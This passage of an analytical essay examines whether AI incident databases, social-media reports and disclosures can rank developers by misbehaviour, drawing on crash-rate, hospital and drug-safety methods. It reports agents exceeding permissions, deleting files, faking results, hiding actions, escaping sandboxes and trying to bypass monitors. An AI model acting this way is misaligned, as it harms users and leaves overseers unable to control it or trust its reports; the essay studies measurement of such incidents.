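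The researchers tried averaging scores from Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the average agreed slightly less with human scores than Claude's scores alone did. That is a reasonable argument for using one grader, but it doesn't test for favouritism. That would require comparing Claude's scores with human scores separately for each company, or changing the product names in a sample of posts and checking whether the scores changed.

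### What the rise in incidents can mean

The number of incidents grew much faster than discussion of them. The table compares the first and last months of the search.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Reports that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

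The middle row helps check whether incidents rose only because people became more interested in misbehaving AI. The share of screened reports that held up as credible roughly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, whereas greater interest alone would probably have made reports and incidents grow at a similar pace.

This makes a surge of interest a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether agents behaved worse or people used them more. Several agentic products came out during these months, including OpenClaw, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Someone whose agent has just deleted a folder can post a screenshot of the command, which is the sort of evidence that scores 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, changed reporting habits and a greater tendency to scheme as possible causes.

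They also write that their method "cannot determine the relative propensities of models to scheme". For that they would need a measure of exposure, which posts on X can't provide.

Collecting reports from X introduces further distortions. Its users lean towards technology professionals, so coding agents are probably overrepresented, while a chatbot used mainly in schools or hospitals would barely appear. Staff at many companies can't publish transcripts of their work. Grok replies to people on X itself, so its mistakes there are public from the start, whereas the same mistake by a rival in a private chat appears only if the user shares it.

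The study is much better at showing that a behaviour happens at all. It found agents widening their own permissions, faking results and working around explicit prohibitions in ordinary use, whereas previous evidence had come mostly from experiments. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that these behaviours happen, even though the sample is skewed.

### A naive ranking of companies

Allmendinger and colleagues built the combined database of 9,001 incidents to find out whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes. Their main analysis therefore covers only the 1,901 incidents that involve a company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and for which there are company filings from both before and after the incident. In a count by company, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft together account for 76% of these incidents.

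OpenAI is missing from the 1,901 because it is privately held. In the wider collection, it is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The private companies with the next most incidents are TikTok, Anthropic and X. Taken at face value, these counts would mean that Alphabet's AI behaves worst, OpenAI's second worst, and Anthropic's better than TikTok's.

The comparison with TikTok shows that the order has little to do with alignment. These companies' systems do different jobs, and the database counts incidents from all of them. In one Alphabet incident from November 2024, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In another from the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Only the first concerns how a language model treated a user. Tesla's entries are largely about driver assistance, and some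 of Amazon's are about warehouse systems that injured workers.

The order also changes with the choice of databases. The MIT tracker's list of developers, which uses only the AI Incident Database, ranks OpenAI first and Meta second. Adding two more databases put Alphabet first.

Ranking models also requires knowing whose model each product used, and the study mostly doesn't record this. When it reports results by company, it assigns each incident to whoever deployed the system, and to the provider only if no deployer is known. It leaves out a developer whose general-purpose model was only a component of another company's product. Adding these suppliers as a check brought in just 53 more incidents and hardly changed the results. But the check covers only SEC-registered companies, so it can't show how many incidents OpenAI or Anthropic would gain from products built on their models.

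This study also used Claude models to label incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all of them, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 (kappa 0.92). Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed well on who had provided a system (0.86–0.92) but less consistently on who had deployed it (0.66–0.84), the label that determines most company totals. Because two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with a human.

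Allmendinger and colleagues caution that relying on the media leaves gaps and overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. Companies' own SEC filings do little to fill the gaps, since companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents there. The researchers present their results as patterns in disclosure and warn against reading them as findings about individual filings.

### Testing press-based counts against mandatory reports

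Analysts can check an incident count based on press reports only where a fuller record of the same events exists. California's mandatory collision reports for driverless cars are one such record. Abraham and colleagues compare these reports with the AI Incident Database over what they count as 85 overlapping months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

The weak correlation of 0.123 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one series that the other accounts for, here about 1.5%. Knowing that the database had a busy month is therefore almost no help in predicting how many collisions companies reported.

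The correlation is weak partly because the monthly counts are small. The database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. Even if journalists covered the same share of collisions every month, a given month could have no entries or two by chance, which would keep the correlation low. The two sources also differ in scope, because the database includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver assistance, which a human supervises.

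The second statistic, a kappa of 0.062, tests whether the two sources would lead to the same judgement about the state of the problem. Abraham and colleagues sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", using the number of incidents and the recent trend. They did this once with the database and once with the state's reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. This kappa uses the formula given above, except that any mismatch counts the same:

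**kappa = 1 − (84.7% ÷ 90.3%) = 0.062**

Again, part of the result was almost unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The state had at least one collision report every month, so its reports never indicated that phase, and agreement could not have exceeded 46%. But the database also matched the state's reports poorly in the remaining months. When it indicated the "endemic and mitigated" phase, the state's reports were spread almost evenly over the other five.

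In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her, and the company suspended operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but the AI Incident Database listed somewhat more driverless-car incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a burst of media coverage. It wasn't statistically significant, but a reader couldn't have told from the database that collisions had dropped.

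The researchers think experts can get more from the database than a formula can. To show this, they excluded the Tesla cases, focused on California and read the reports themselves. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion around June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. Two matched important shifts in the state's collision data.

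This is a sensible way to use the database, but the demonstration is modest. The people who read the reports had already analysed the state's data, so the test wasn't blind. They also assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, and that changes in the number of incidents therefore mostly reflect how much the cars drive. This assumption helps to identify when a fleet grew or shrank, but it doesn't help to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than Cruise's, because it sets aside the differences in safety that such a comparison needs to measure.

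The California comparison tests whether a source tracks changes over time, but a source can fail that test and still rank companies correctly. Suppose one company has 200 collisions and another has 100, and reporters cover a random tenth of each company's collisions. The monthly counts would track the true ones poorly, but the totals would be about 20 and 10, in the right order. Conversely, a database could track the monthly total closely but rank companies wrongly because it covers a famous company three times as thoroughly as an obscure one.

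Testing a ranking directly would require comparing each company's entries in the database with its collision reports to the state. Abraham and colleagues split the state's 793 reports by manufacturer but didn't compare those counts with the database's totals for each company. Waymo and Cruise filed most of the reports, so such a test would have few companies to rank, and it would also need the number of miles each one drove.

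## Dividing incidents by use

Miles are a natural measure of car use, but language models have no equally natural unit. An analyst can divide a model's incidents by users, conversations, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), hours of agent work, or actions taken with permission to change something. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose the records of two models contain only unauthorised actions, such as deleting a user's files, and include every one that occurred.

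| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Users | 20 million | 2 million |
| Conversations | 200 million | 100 million |
| Actions with permissions | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million users | 2 | 5 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Incidents per million actions | 4 | 10 |

A has the lower incident rate per user and per action, but B has the lower rate per conversation. B's users talk to it often but seldom let it take actions, so most of its conversations could not have led to a deleted file. Counting those conversations makes B look safer than it is. Actions are the best denominator here because each one is an opportunity for this kind of harm. Conversations would be better for measuring dangerous advice, and someone who wants to know their own chance of being affected might reasonably prefer the rate per user.

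Tokens and hours can mislead in other ways. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses more tokens on the same task, which lowers its incident rate per token even if it behaves no better. An agent that works twice as fast takes twice as many actions in an hour, so its hourly incident rate doubles even if each action is just as safe.

Santoro describes the same difficulty in hospitals. The denominator could be every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees, so counting outputs gives a much lower rate than counting encounters for the same harms. Clinicians' responses to recommendations are closest to the point where AI affects care, but most hospital record systems don't flag those decisions.

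### What developers publish about use

Analysts have to use whatever figures are available. OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, for which Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. The usual figure for Google's Gemini is monthly users. Someone who opens an app once a month counts in every monthly total but in only about a quarter of the weekly ones. Dividing Gemini's incidents by monthly users and ChatGPT's by weekly users would therefore favour Gemini.

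*Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses both of these series and three more. Daily messages to ChatGPT measure use more directly than user numbers, but the series has no figure for 2023 and no counterpart for Gemini. Totals of tokens served are available for several providers, but the AI in Google's search engine inflates Google's total. For the last series, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates business spending on developer interfaces across the whole market. This spending depends on prices as well as use, and it excludes models that companies run in-house.

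Neither study gives a user count for Claude, Grok or Meta's assistant. For Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, Mengesha and colleagues cite 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. These figures don't separate ordinary chat from agent work, so we can't use them to measure exposure on each surface, which is necessary for calculating a standardised rate.

### Comparing the growth of incidents and use

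*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines the five usage series into one index and the incident series into another. It compares the two to see whether incidents are growing more slowly than use, as deaths per mile driven fell when cars became safer. It divides each series by its 2023 value, where one exists, and averages the results, counting business spending twice.

The incident index combines generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, a series from OpenAI and a series from Anthropic. Each company series averages figures such as account bans, moderation actions and reports of child sexual abuse material. By 2025, the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level, and the usage index was 19.26 times its 2023 level.

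**incident-to-usage ratio = 3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196**

The ratio is set to 1 for 2023, so it fell by about 80% in two years. The fall doesn't depend on any one series. Leaving out each series in turn gives a 2025 ratio between 0.11 and 0.31, and leaving out two at a time still gives a clear fall in 35 of 36 cases. The exception measures incidents using only the two companies' disclosures, which have little data for 2023.

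A test like this can't detect a bias that affects most of the series, and the paper describes several such biases. News coverage grows with public interest in AI, but individual incidents attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the ratio fell partly because journalists lost interest. The company figures have the detection bias described earlier and also include harms that the company prevented.

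Every series is measured against its own starting value, so including prevented harms raises the incident index only if they grow faster than the rest. The paper argues that counting them inflates the index and so makes its conclusion more cautious, but that doesn't follow.

The fall is much smaller when the measures of incidents and use are most closely matched. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. The combined index fell by an average of more than half each year. OpenAI may have been catching a larger share of violations by 2025, which would hide some real improvement, but this difference is a reason to doubt the size of the 80% fall.

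The paper calls its finding "directional but not definitive", which seems about right given that it rests on three annual data points and an incident index that mixes lawsuits with banned accounts. The lead author works for an AI insurance company. The index also pools all developers, so it doesn't show which one improved most.

### Estimating a rate for one kind of harm

Mengesha and colleagues avoid mixing different harms in their self-harm study by asking one narrow question. The exposure they use is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harm is bad responses in those same conversations.

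The researchers grade evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. Tier 2 combines several partial sources, and Tier 3 uses a range supplied by experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains, which is Tier 4. Each result gets the confidence level of its weakest input.

No company publishes the number of these conversations, so the self-harm estimate is Tier 2. The researchers start with ChatGPT's weekly users and estimate the total for all chatbots from ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from roughly 75% to 60%. They then count only the users in the United States, about 18% of the total. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers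 apply that percentage to all the users they counted.

The last input, the share of bad responses, comes from OpenAI's own grading of its models. The researchers read the company's figures as 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September (after the release of GPT-5), and 8% from October (after an update). These inputs give the following figures for the first and last months.

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
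|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users, worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Weekly users of all chatbots, US | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with bad responses | 60% | 8% |
| Bad conversations per week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

The monthly figures add up to the annual totals quoted earlier, which were 2.4 million bad conversations out of 4 million in 2024 and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025. The rate of bad conversations fell from 0.60 to 0.33.

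On the same inputs, bad conversations rose to roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025 and then fell by about four fifths before the end of the year, a change the annual totals don't show. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

The rate of 0.60 for 2024 is OpenAI's 60%, which the researchers assumed for every month of that year. The 0.33 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted towards months with more conversations. User numbers affect only those weights, so the whole fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's grading.

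That makes the grading's limits important. OpenAI published no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the researchers applied the 60% to those too. OpenAI also graded "challenging" conversations, and its models probably handled easier ones better. If so, the true rate was lower in both years.

The estimate uses incident databases only to set a minimum for the amount of harm. Of the 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, six concern individual people, three are safety tests, and three are general stories that each cover many cases. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories left three cases. Dividing either database's raw count by 12 million conversations would give a meaningless rate.

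### How sure the estimate is

To allow for error, the researchers give each total an uncertainty factor, 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means that the 2025 harm total has a 95% range from 2 million to 8 million. A simulation then draws all four totals at random many times and calculates the change in the rate each time:

**change in rate = ln(harm in 2025 ÷ harm in 2024) − ln(exposure in 2025 ÷ exposure in 2024)**

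Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative result means the rate fell. The central estimates give 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59, a fall of about 44%.

The 58.6% mentioned earlier is the simulation's weight for "mitigating", in which exposure rose while the rate fell. "Escalating", in which both rose, gets 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" gets 31.6%. These weights differ from plain probabilities because of how the researchers count the draws. By the paper's formulas, the rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%, and only the difference, about 68%, counts towards the named categories. This rule is deliberately cautious, so the 58.6% shouldn't be read as little better than a coin toss.

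The simulation also treats the four totals as independent, although the harm totals were calculated from the exposure totals. If the true share of users in distress were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, harm and exposure would both double and the rate wouldn't change, but the simulation includes that kind of error in the rate's uncertainty. The more serious uncertainty is whether other companies' chatbots respond as OpenAI's do, and a rough factor of 2 may or may not cover it.

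This last assumption rules out any ranking between companies. The calculation gives Gemini, Claude and Character.AI the same share of users in distress and the same share of bad responses as ChatGPT, so all four have the same rate. Character.AI is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases, and it designs its characters to agree with users. It could easily be worse than ChatGPT, but the calculation would not show it. A ranking would need both shares from every company, and by May 2026 Google had not published the share of Gemini users in distress.

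Mengesha and colleagues defend their estimate as a trend, in which a constant bias cancels out, as with the biased grader described earlier. For misuse, sometimes even a trend can't be estimated. The researchers declined to give an estimate for AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The denominator would be the number of attempted attacks, but attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks mostly go unreported.

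### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are the easiest case, but companies must report only their crashes, not their miles, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and the others don't. Santoro is therefore too optimistic in writing that the denominator problem "largely does not exist" for driverless cars because regulators can calculate crashes per mile and compare companies.

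IIHS counted 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Cruise had 50 and Zoox had 10. Waymo had the most crashes, but without the other companies' mileage nobody can say whether it had the highest crash rate.

The missing mileage also weakens estimates for the whole industry. Mengesha and colleagues put the rate at 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The crash counts, 537 and 1,021, come from federal reports, but the researchers extrapolated the 2025 mileage from Waymo's public milestones and its share of the industry. They averaged two estimates of that share, as one source implies 49% and another 68%. Using only one of them would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, so the rate falls either way, but by very different amounts.

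Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal reports. This can show that some kinds of crash make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', but not how often driverless cars crash. A company with a reassuring mix could still have a high crash rate.

Waymo's published mileage allows a much better comparison. The latest peer-reviewed study on Waymo's list, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver. It sorts crashes into 11 types and compares their rates with human rates calculated from police-reported crashes and state mileage data.

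Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. According to Human Progress, the reductions were 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 93% for single-vehicle crashes. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports that suspected serious injuries were down 85%.

Waymo's *Safety Impact* page applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. It gives 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The page isn't itself peer-reviewed, but Waymo publishes the underlying data so others can check it.

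### Disputes over roads and definitions

Crash rates can be compared fairly only when the cars drive on similar roads. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If one company operated in each city and both had cars exactly as safe as local drivers, their injury crash rates would differ more than threefold. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average.

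Agreeing on what counts as a crash is harder. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas about half of all crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

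IIHS adjusted the driverless side of the comparison instead. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind its announcement, researchers judged which of 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The study is independent of Waymo but was still a preprint in July 2026.

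Both analyses favour Waymo overall, yet they put its cities in different orders.

| Reduction compared with human drivers | Phoenix | Los Angeles | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: crashes with a reported injury, to June 2026 | 71% | 65% | 90% |
| IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | 76% | 71% | 35% |

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in the first row and its worst in the second. The rows cover different periods and types of crash, so both could be right. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's low figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable. If the definition of a crash can change how one company's cities rank, it could also change how companies rank against each other.

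The rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles, since a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet records each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make the fleet look much worse.

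Abraham and colleagues compare 1.67 incidents per million miles for driverless cars with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The human figure appears to count crashes, not the vehicles involved. They give other reasons not to rely on the comparison. Their incidents include near misses and come from several places, while their mileage covers only California.

People also disagree about which human drivers to compare with. Streetsblog USA calls the average driver a low bar because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in which the age of the car made little difference. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers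 of the newest cars. Comparing Waymo with sober drivers would require an estimate of how many miles they drive, and Waymo says local figures are difficult to produce.

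## Correcting for who looks and who reports

Even with mileage data, Waymo's comparison with human drivers had to correct for the roughly one third of human drivers' injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Waymo could do this because it had an estimate of that share, but nobody has a similar estimate for AI incidents. The unreported share probably differs a lot between AI companies, since each decides how closely to monitor its models and how much to publish.

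### Six stages between an event and a count

If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, several things have to happen before the deletion appears in an incident database. The customer has to notice that the files are gone and blame the agent, not a colleague or an ordinary software bug. Someone has to write down what happened and tell people outside the company. The database's editors then have to find the story and decide that it fits their definition of an incident.

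In the formula for recorded incidents, noticing and attribution make up the detection probability, and the other four steps make up the reporting probability. Each step acts only on the incidents that got through the one before, so the shares multiply:

**share recorded = noticed × attributed × written down × disclosed × picked up × in scope**

If Model A's incidents have an 80% chance of getting through each step, about 26% of them end up in the database. If Model B's incidents have a 60% chance, fewer than 5% do. Model A would have more than five times as many entries as Model B for the same number of incidents, even though the gap at each step is fairly modest.

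Real incidents get lost at different steps. Anthropic missed one of the four break-ins in its first review of its cyber tests. RubyGems noticed a flood of malicious packages but couldn't confirm that an AI was involved. An agent's near miss can pass the first five steps and still be left out of a database that accepts only actual harm.

It matters where incidents get lost, because no remedy works on every step. A law that forces companies to disclose incidents won't reveal the ones they never notice, and a database that searches the news more thoroughly will still miss those they keep private.

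### METR's 44 incidents

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a list of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR collected the cases for a report on risks in February and March 2026 and adds new ones as it finds them. The list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is closer to a record of misalignment incidents than the general databases are.

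METR scores each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to hide its actions). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The list is good evidence that agents overreach and deceive, but its sources make it a poor basis for ranking developers.

| Where METR found the incidents | Incidents |
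|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

Among the 24 incidents from public sources, Anthropic has seven times as many as OpenAI, and no other developer has any. Ranking developers by these counts would put Anthropic last and reward the companies that published nothing METR could use.

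METR used a language-model agent to search public documents and included every individual incident described in enough detail. A developer that published only a percentage would have had no incidents on the list. Anthropic could have kept all 21 incidents off the list by leaving the case descriptions out of its system cards, without changing its models.

Differences in reporting can badly distort a ranking. If one company has 30 incidents and describes 21 of them, while another has 300 and describes three, the first looks seven times worse on the list even though the second has ten times as many incidents. In the real list, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had equally many incidents if Anthropic had described seven times as large a share of its incidents as OpenAI did. That is quite possible, since the list compares a set of system cards with one blog post.

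Comparing Anthropic's models with each other avoids some of this problem, because one company wrote all the cards. Mythos Preview has 13 incidents, Opus 4.7 has seven and Opus 4.6 has one. But Anthropic may have watched Mythos Preview more closely or described its behaviour at greater length, and the list has no usage figures for any of the models.

The 18 incidents from METR's own evaluations don't depend on what a company chose to disclose. However, METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and selected the most interesting ones after what it calls a "quick and ad-hoc review". A count of the 18 by model would therefore partly measure what METR found interesting. Each model's total number of cheating solutions, divided by its number of attempts, would be a much better basis for comparison.

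The two anonymous incidents count against nobody. If companies expected a ranking, they would have a good reason to share more of their incidents anonymously.

METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Its most reassuring finding is that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, but an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list.

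Weighting the incidents by severity wouldn't solve the problem either. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to score each incident's severity within its tier, and seven of the incidents involve that model.

### Tens of thousands of undisclosed incidents

In September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The models involved had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites or trying to bypass monitors. The figure comes from unnamed sources, who said many of the incidents were not yet public.

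METR's 44 is less than half a percent of this total, but that percentage doesn't show how much of what happened the list covers, because the two figures measure different things. Mills' total includes both internal tests and real use, and both successful and failed attempts. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave, and METR excludes such tests. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused any real-world harm. The article doesn't divide the total between OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't be used to rank them.

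The total also depends on how much a company tests. Mills cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it couldn't solve the task any other way. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts and a million runs would produce 15,000, so a company that tested more would find more incidents and do worse in a ranking by total.

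Details can also change when other outlets repeat a story. *Rest assured* (2026), Mother Jones' summary of the Axios article, attributes the behaviour to internal safety testing, although Mills' sources said that some of it happened in the real world. Mills wrote that "many" incidents were not yet public, but the summary has "most". An editor who read only the summary would probably classify all the incidents as tests.

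According to Mother Jones, OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior" on 16 September and announced that it would now investigate and report misalignment. Its public record of incidents will probably grow faster, even if its models behave no differently. Anyone comparing OpenAI with a company that has no such policy would have to allow for this.

### Reporting rates and hospital safety

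Hospitals have collected incident reports for much longer than AI companies. England's National Reporting and Learning System, which began in 2003, asks National Health Service staff to report anything that harmed a patient or could have done so. Acute hospitals sent it 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in a single year by 2013. The number rose because staff had started to use the system, not because hospitals had become vastly more dangerous.

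In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether incident reports could separate safer hospitals from less safe ones. Admissions gave them a reasonable measure of exposure, so they calculated each hospital trust's reports per 100 admissions in 2011 and compared these rates with death rates, a patient survey and a staff survey. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the trusts rank in the same order on both measures, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other.

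| Measure compared with a trust's reporting rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for the mix of patients | −0.01 |
| Patients' overall rating of their care | 0.09 |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 |
| Staff had reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

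The correlations with death rates, patients' ratings and the number of incidents staff saw were small enough to be due to chance. The other three were statistically significant. Trusts had more reports if they encouraged reporting and fewer if they punished staff, so ranking them by fewest reports would tend to favour those that punish their staff.

None of these correlations is strong. Even encouragement accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the trusts' ranks. The adjusted death rate is also a disputed measure of safety. Howell and colleagues cite research that found only a weak link between it and avoidable deaths, so their study can't rule out that reporting rates carry some information about safety. But they found no sign of this, and they advise against using reporting rates to assess hospitals.

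Trusts with higher adjusted death rates did tend to report more deaths, with a correlation of 0.16 and borderline statistical significance. This is weak evidence, but it would make sense if staff find it harder to leave a death unreported than a near miss. Severe incidents that outsiders would notice anyway are probably a safer basis for comparing AI companies too, although there are far fewer of them.

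Coverage was very low in both England and the United States. Howell and colleagues cite a review of patients' case notes which found that the English system had captured only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. A US government inspection found a figure of 14% for harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. When coverage is this low, a small improvement can greatly increase the reporting rate. A hospital that raised its coverage from 5% to 10% would double its rate even if it harmed no more patients than before.

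### How drug regulators use reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of possible side effects from consumers, health workers and drug companies. On the page for its current database, the FDA warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often an event occurs, and that the data alone don't indicate how safe a product is. A report doesn't establish that the drug caused the event, and many reports are duplicates. According to the FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, how long a drug has been on the market and publicity about an event can affect whether anyone reports it.

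FDA staff divide the number of reports about a drug by a measure of its use, usually the number of prescriptions that pharmacies dispense, and call the result a reporting ratio. FDA guidance for staff describes this ratio as a way to provide context and generate hypotheses. *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* (2005), the FDA's guidance for drug companies, recommends calculating such rates but advises "extreme caution" when comparing them. The FDA has one national reporting system and good estimates of prescriptions, which have no equivalent for AI models, yet it still doesn't treat these figures as rates of harm.

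A reporting rate is still useful as a minimum. If reports of an event are more common among a drug's users than the event is in the general population, the FDA considers that a potentially strong warning, because under-reporting can only make the reported rate too low. For the same reason, a low reporting rate doesn't show that a drug is safe. Similarly, a developer's published incidents show that it had at least that many. To show that it had more than a competitor, an analyst would also need a maximum for the competitor, which a lack of published incidents doesn't provide.

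Drug-safety researchers also use a measure that needs no exposure figure. It compares the mix of reports about one drug with the mix of reports about all other drugs. One version is the reporting odds ratio, which uses the four numbers in a two-by-two table. The figures here are invented.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

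**reporting odds ratio = (20 ÷ 180) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 99,000) = 11**

A ratio of 1 would mean that liver failure is as prominent among Drug X's reports as among reports for other drugs. A ratio of 11 means it is much more prominent and someone should investigate. If twice as many people took Drug X, both 20 and 180 would double and the ratio would stay the same. It would also stay the same if doctors reported half as many of the drug's side effects, as long as they underreported liver failure and other events equally.

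The drug's overall level of harm cancels out in the same way. If Drug X caused ten times as many side effects of every kind, the counts would be 200 and 1,800 and the ratio would still be 11. If a new formula halved every side effect except liver failure, the counts would be 20 and 90 and the ratio would rise to 22, even though the drug had become safer. The ratio therefore can't rank drugs by safety. The FDA treats high scores of this kind as leads, and its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on the quarterly list doesn't mean the drug has the risk.

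An analyst could use the same ratio to check whether deleted files make up an unusually large share of one coding agent's incidents. That could help its developer decide what to fix, but it wouldn't show whether the agent misbehaves more than its rivals. Publicity can also distort the mix of reported incidents. After the story about Summer Yue's mailbox, OpenClaw's users may have become more likely to report deleted emails than other failures.

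Under the FDA's approach, even one well-documented report can count as a signal, particularly if the event goes away when the patient stops taking the drug and comes back when the patient takes it again. Developers can do something similar by rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, as Anthropic did with its break-ins.

### Estimating the total from two sources

Ecologists have a method called capture–recapture for counting animals they can't see. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. With incidents, two databases take the place of the two catches:

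**estimated total = n1 × n2 ÷ m**

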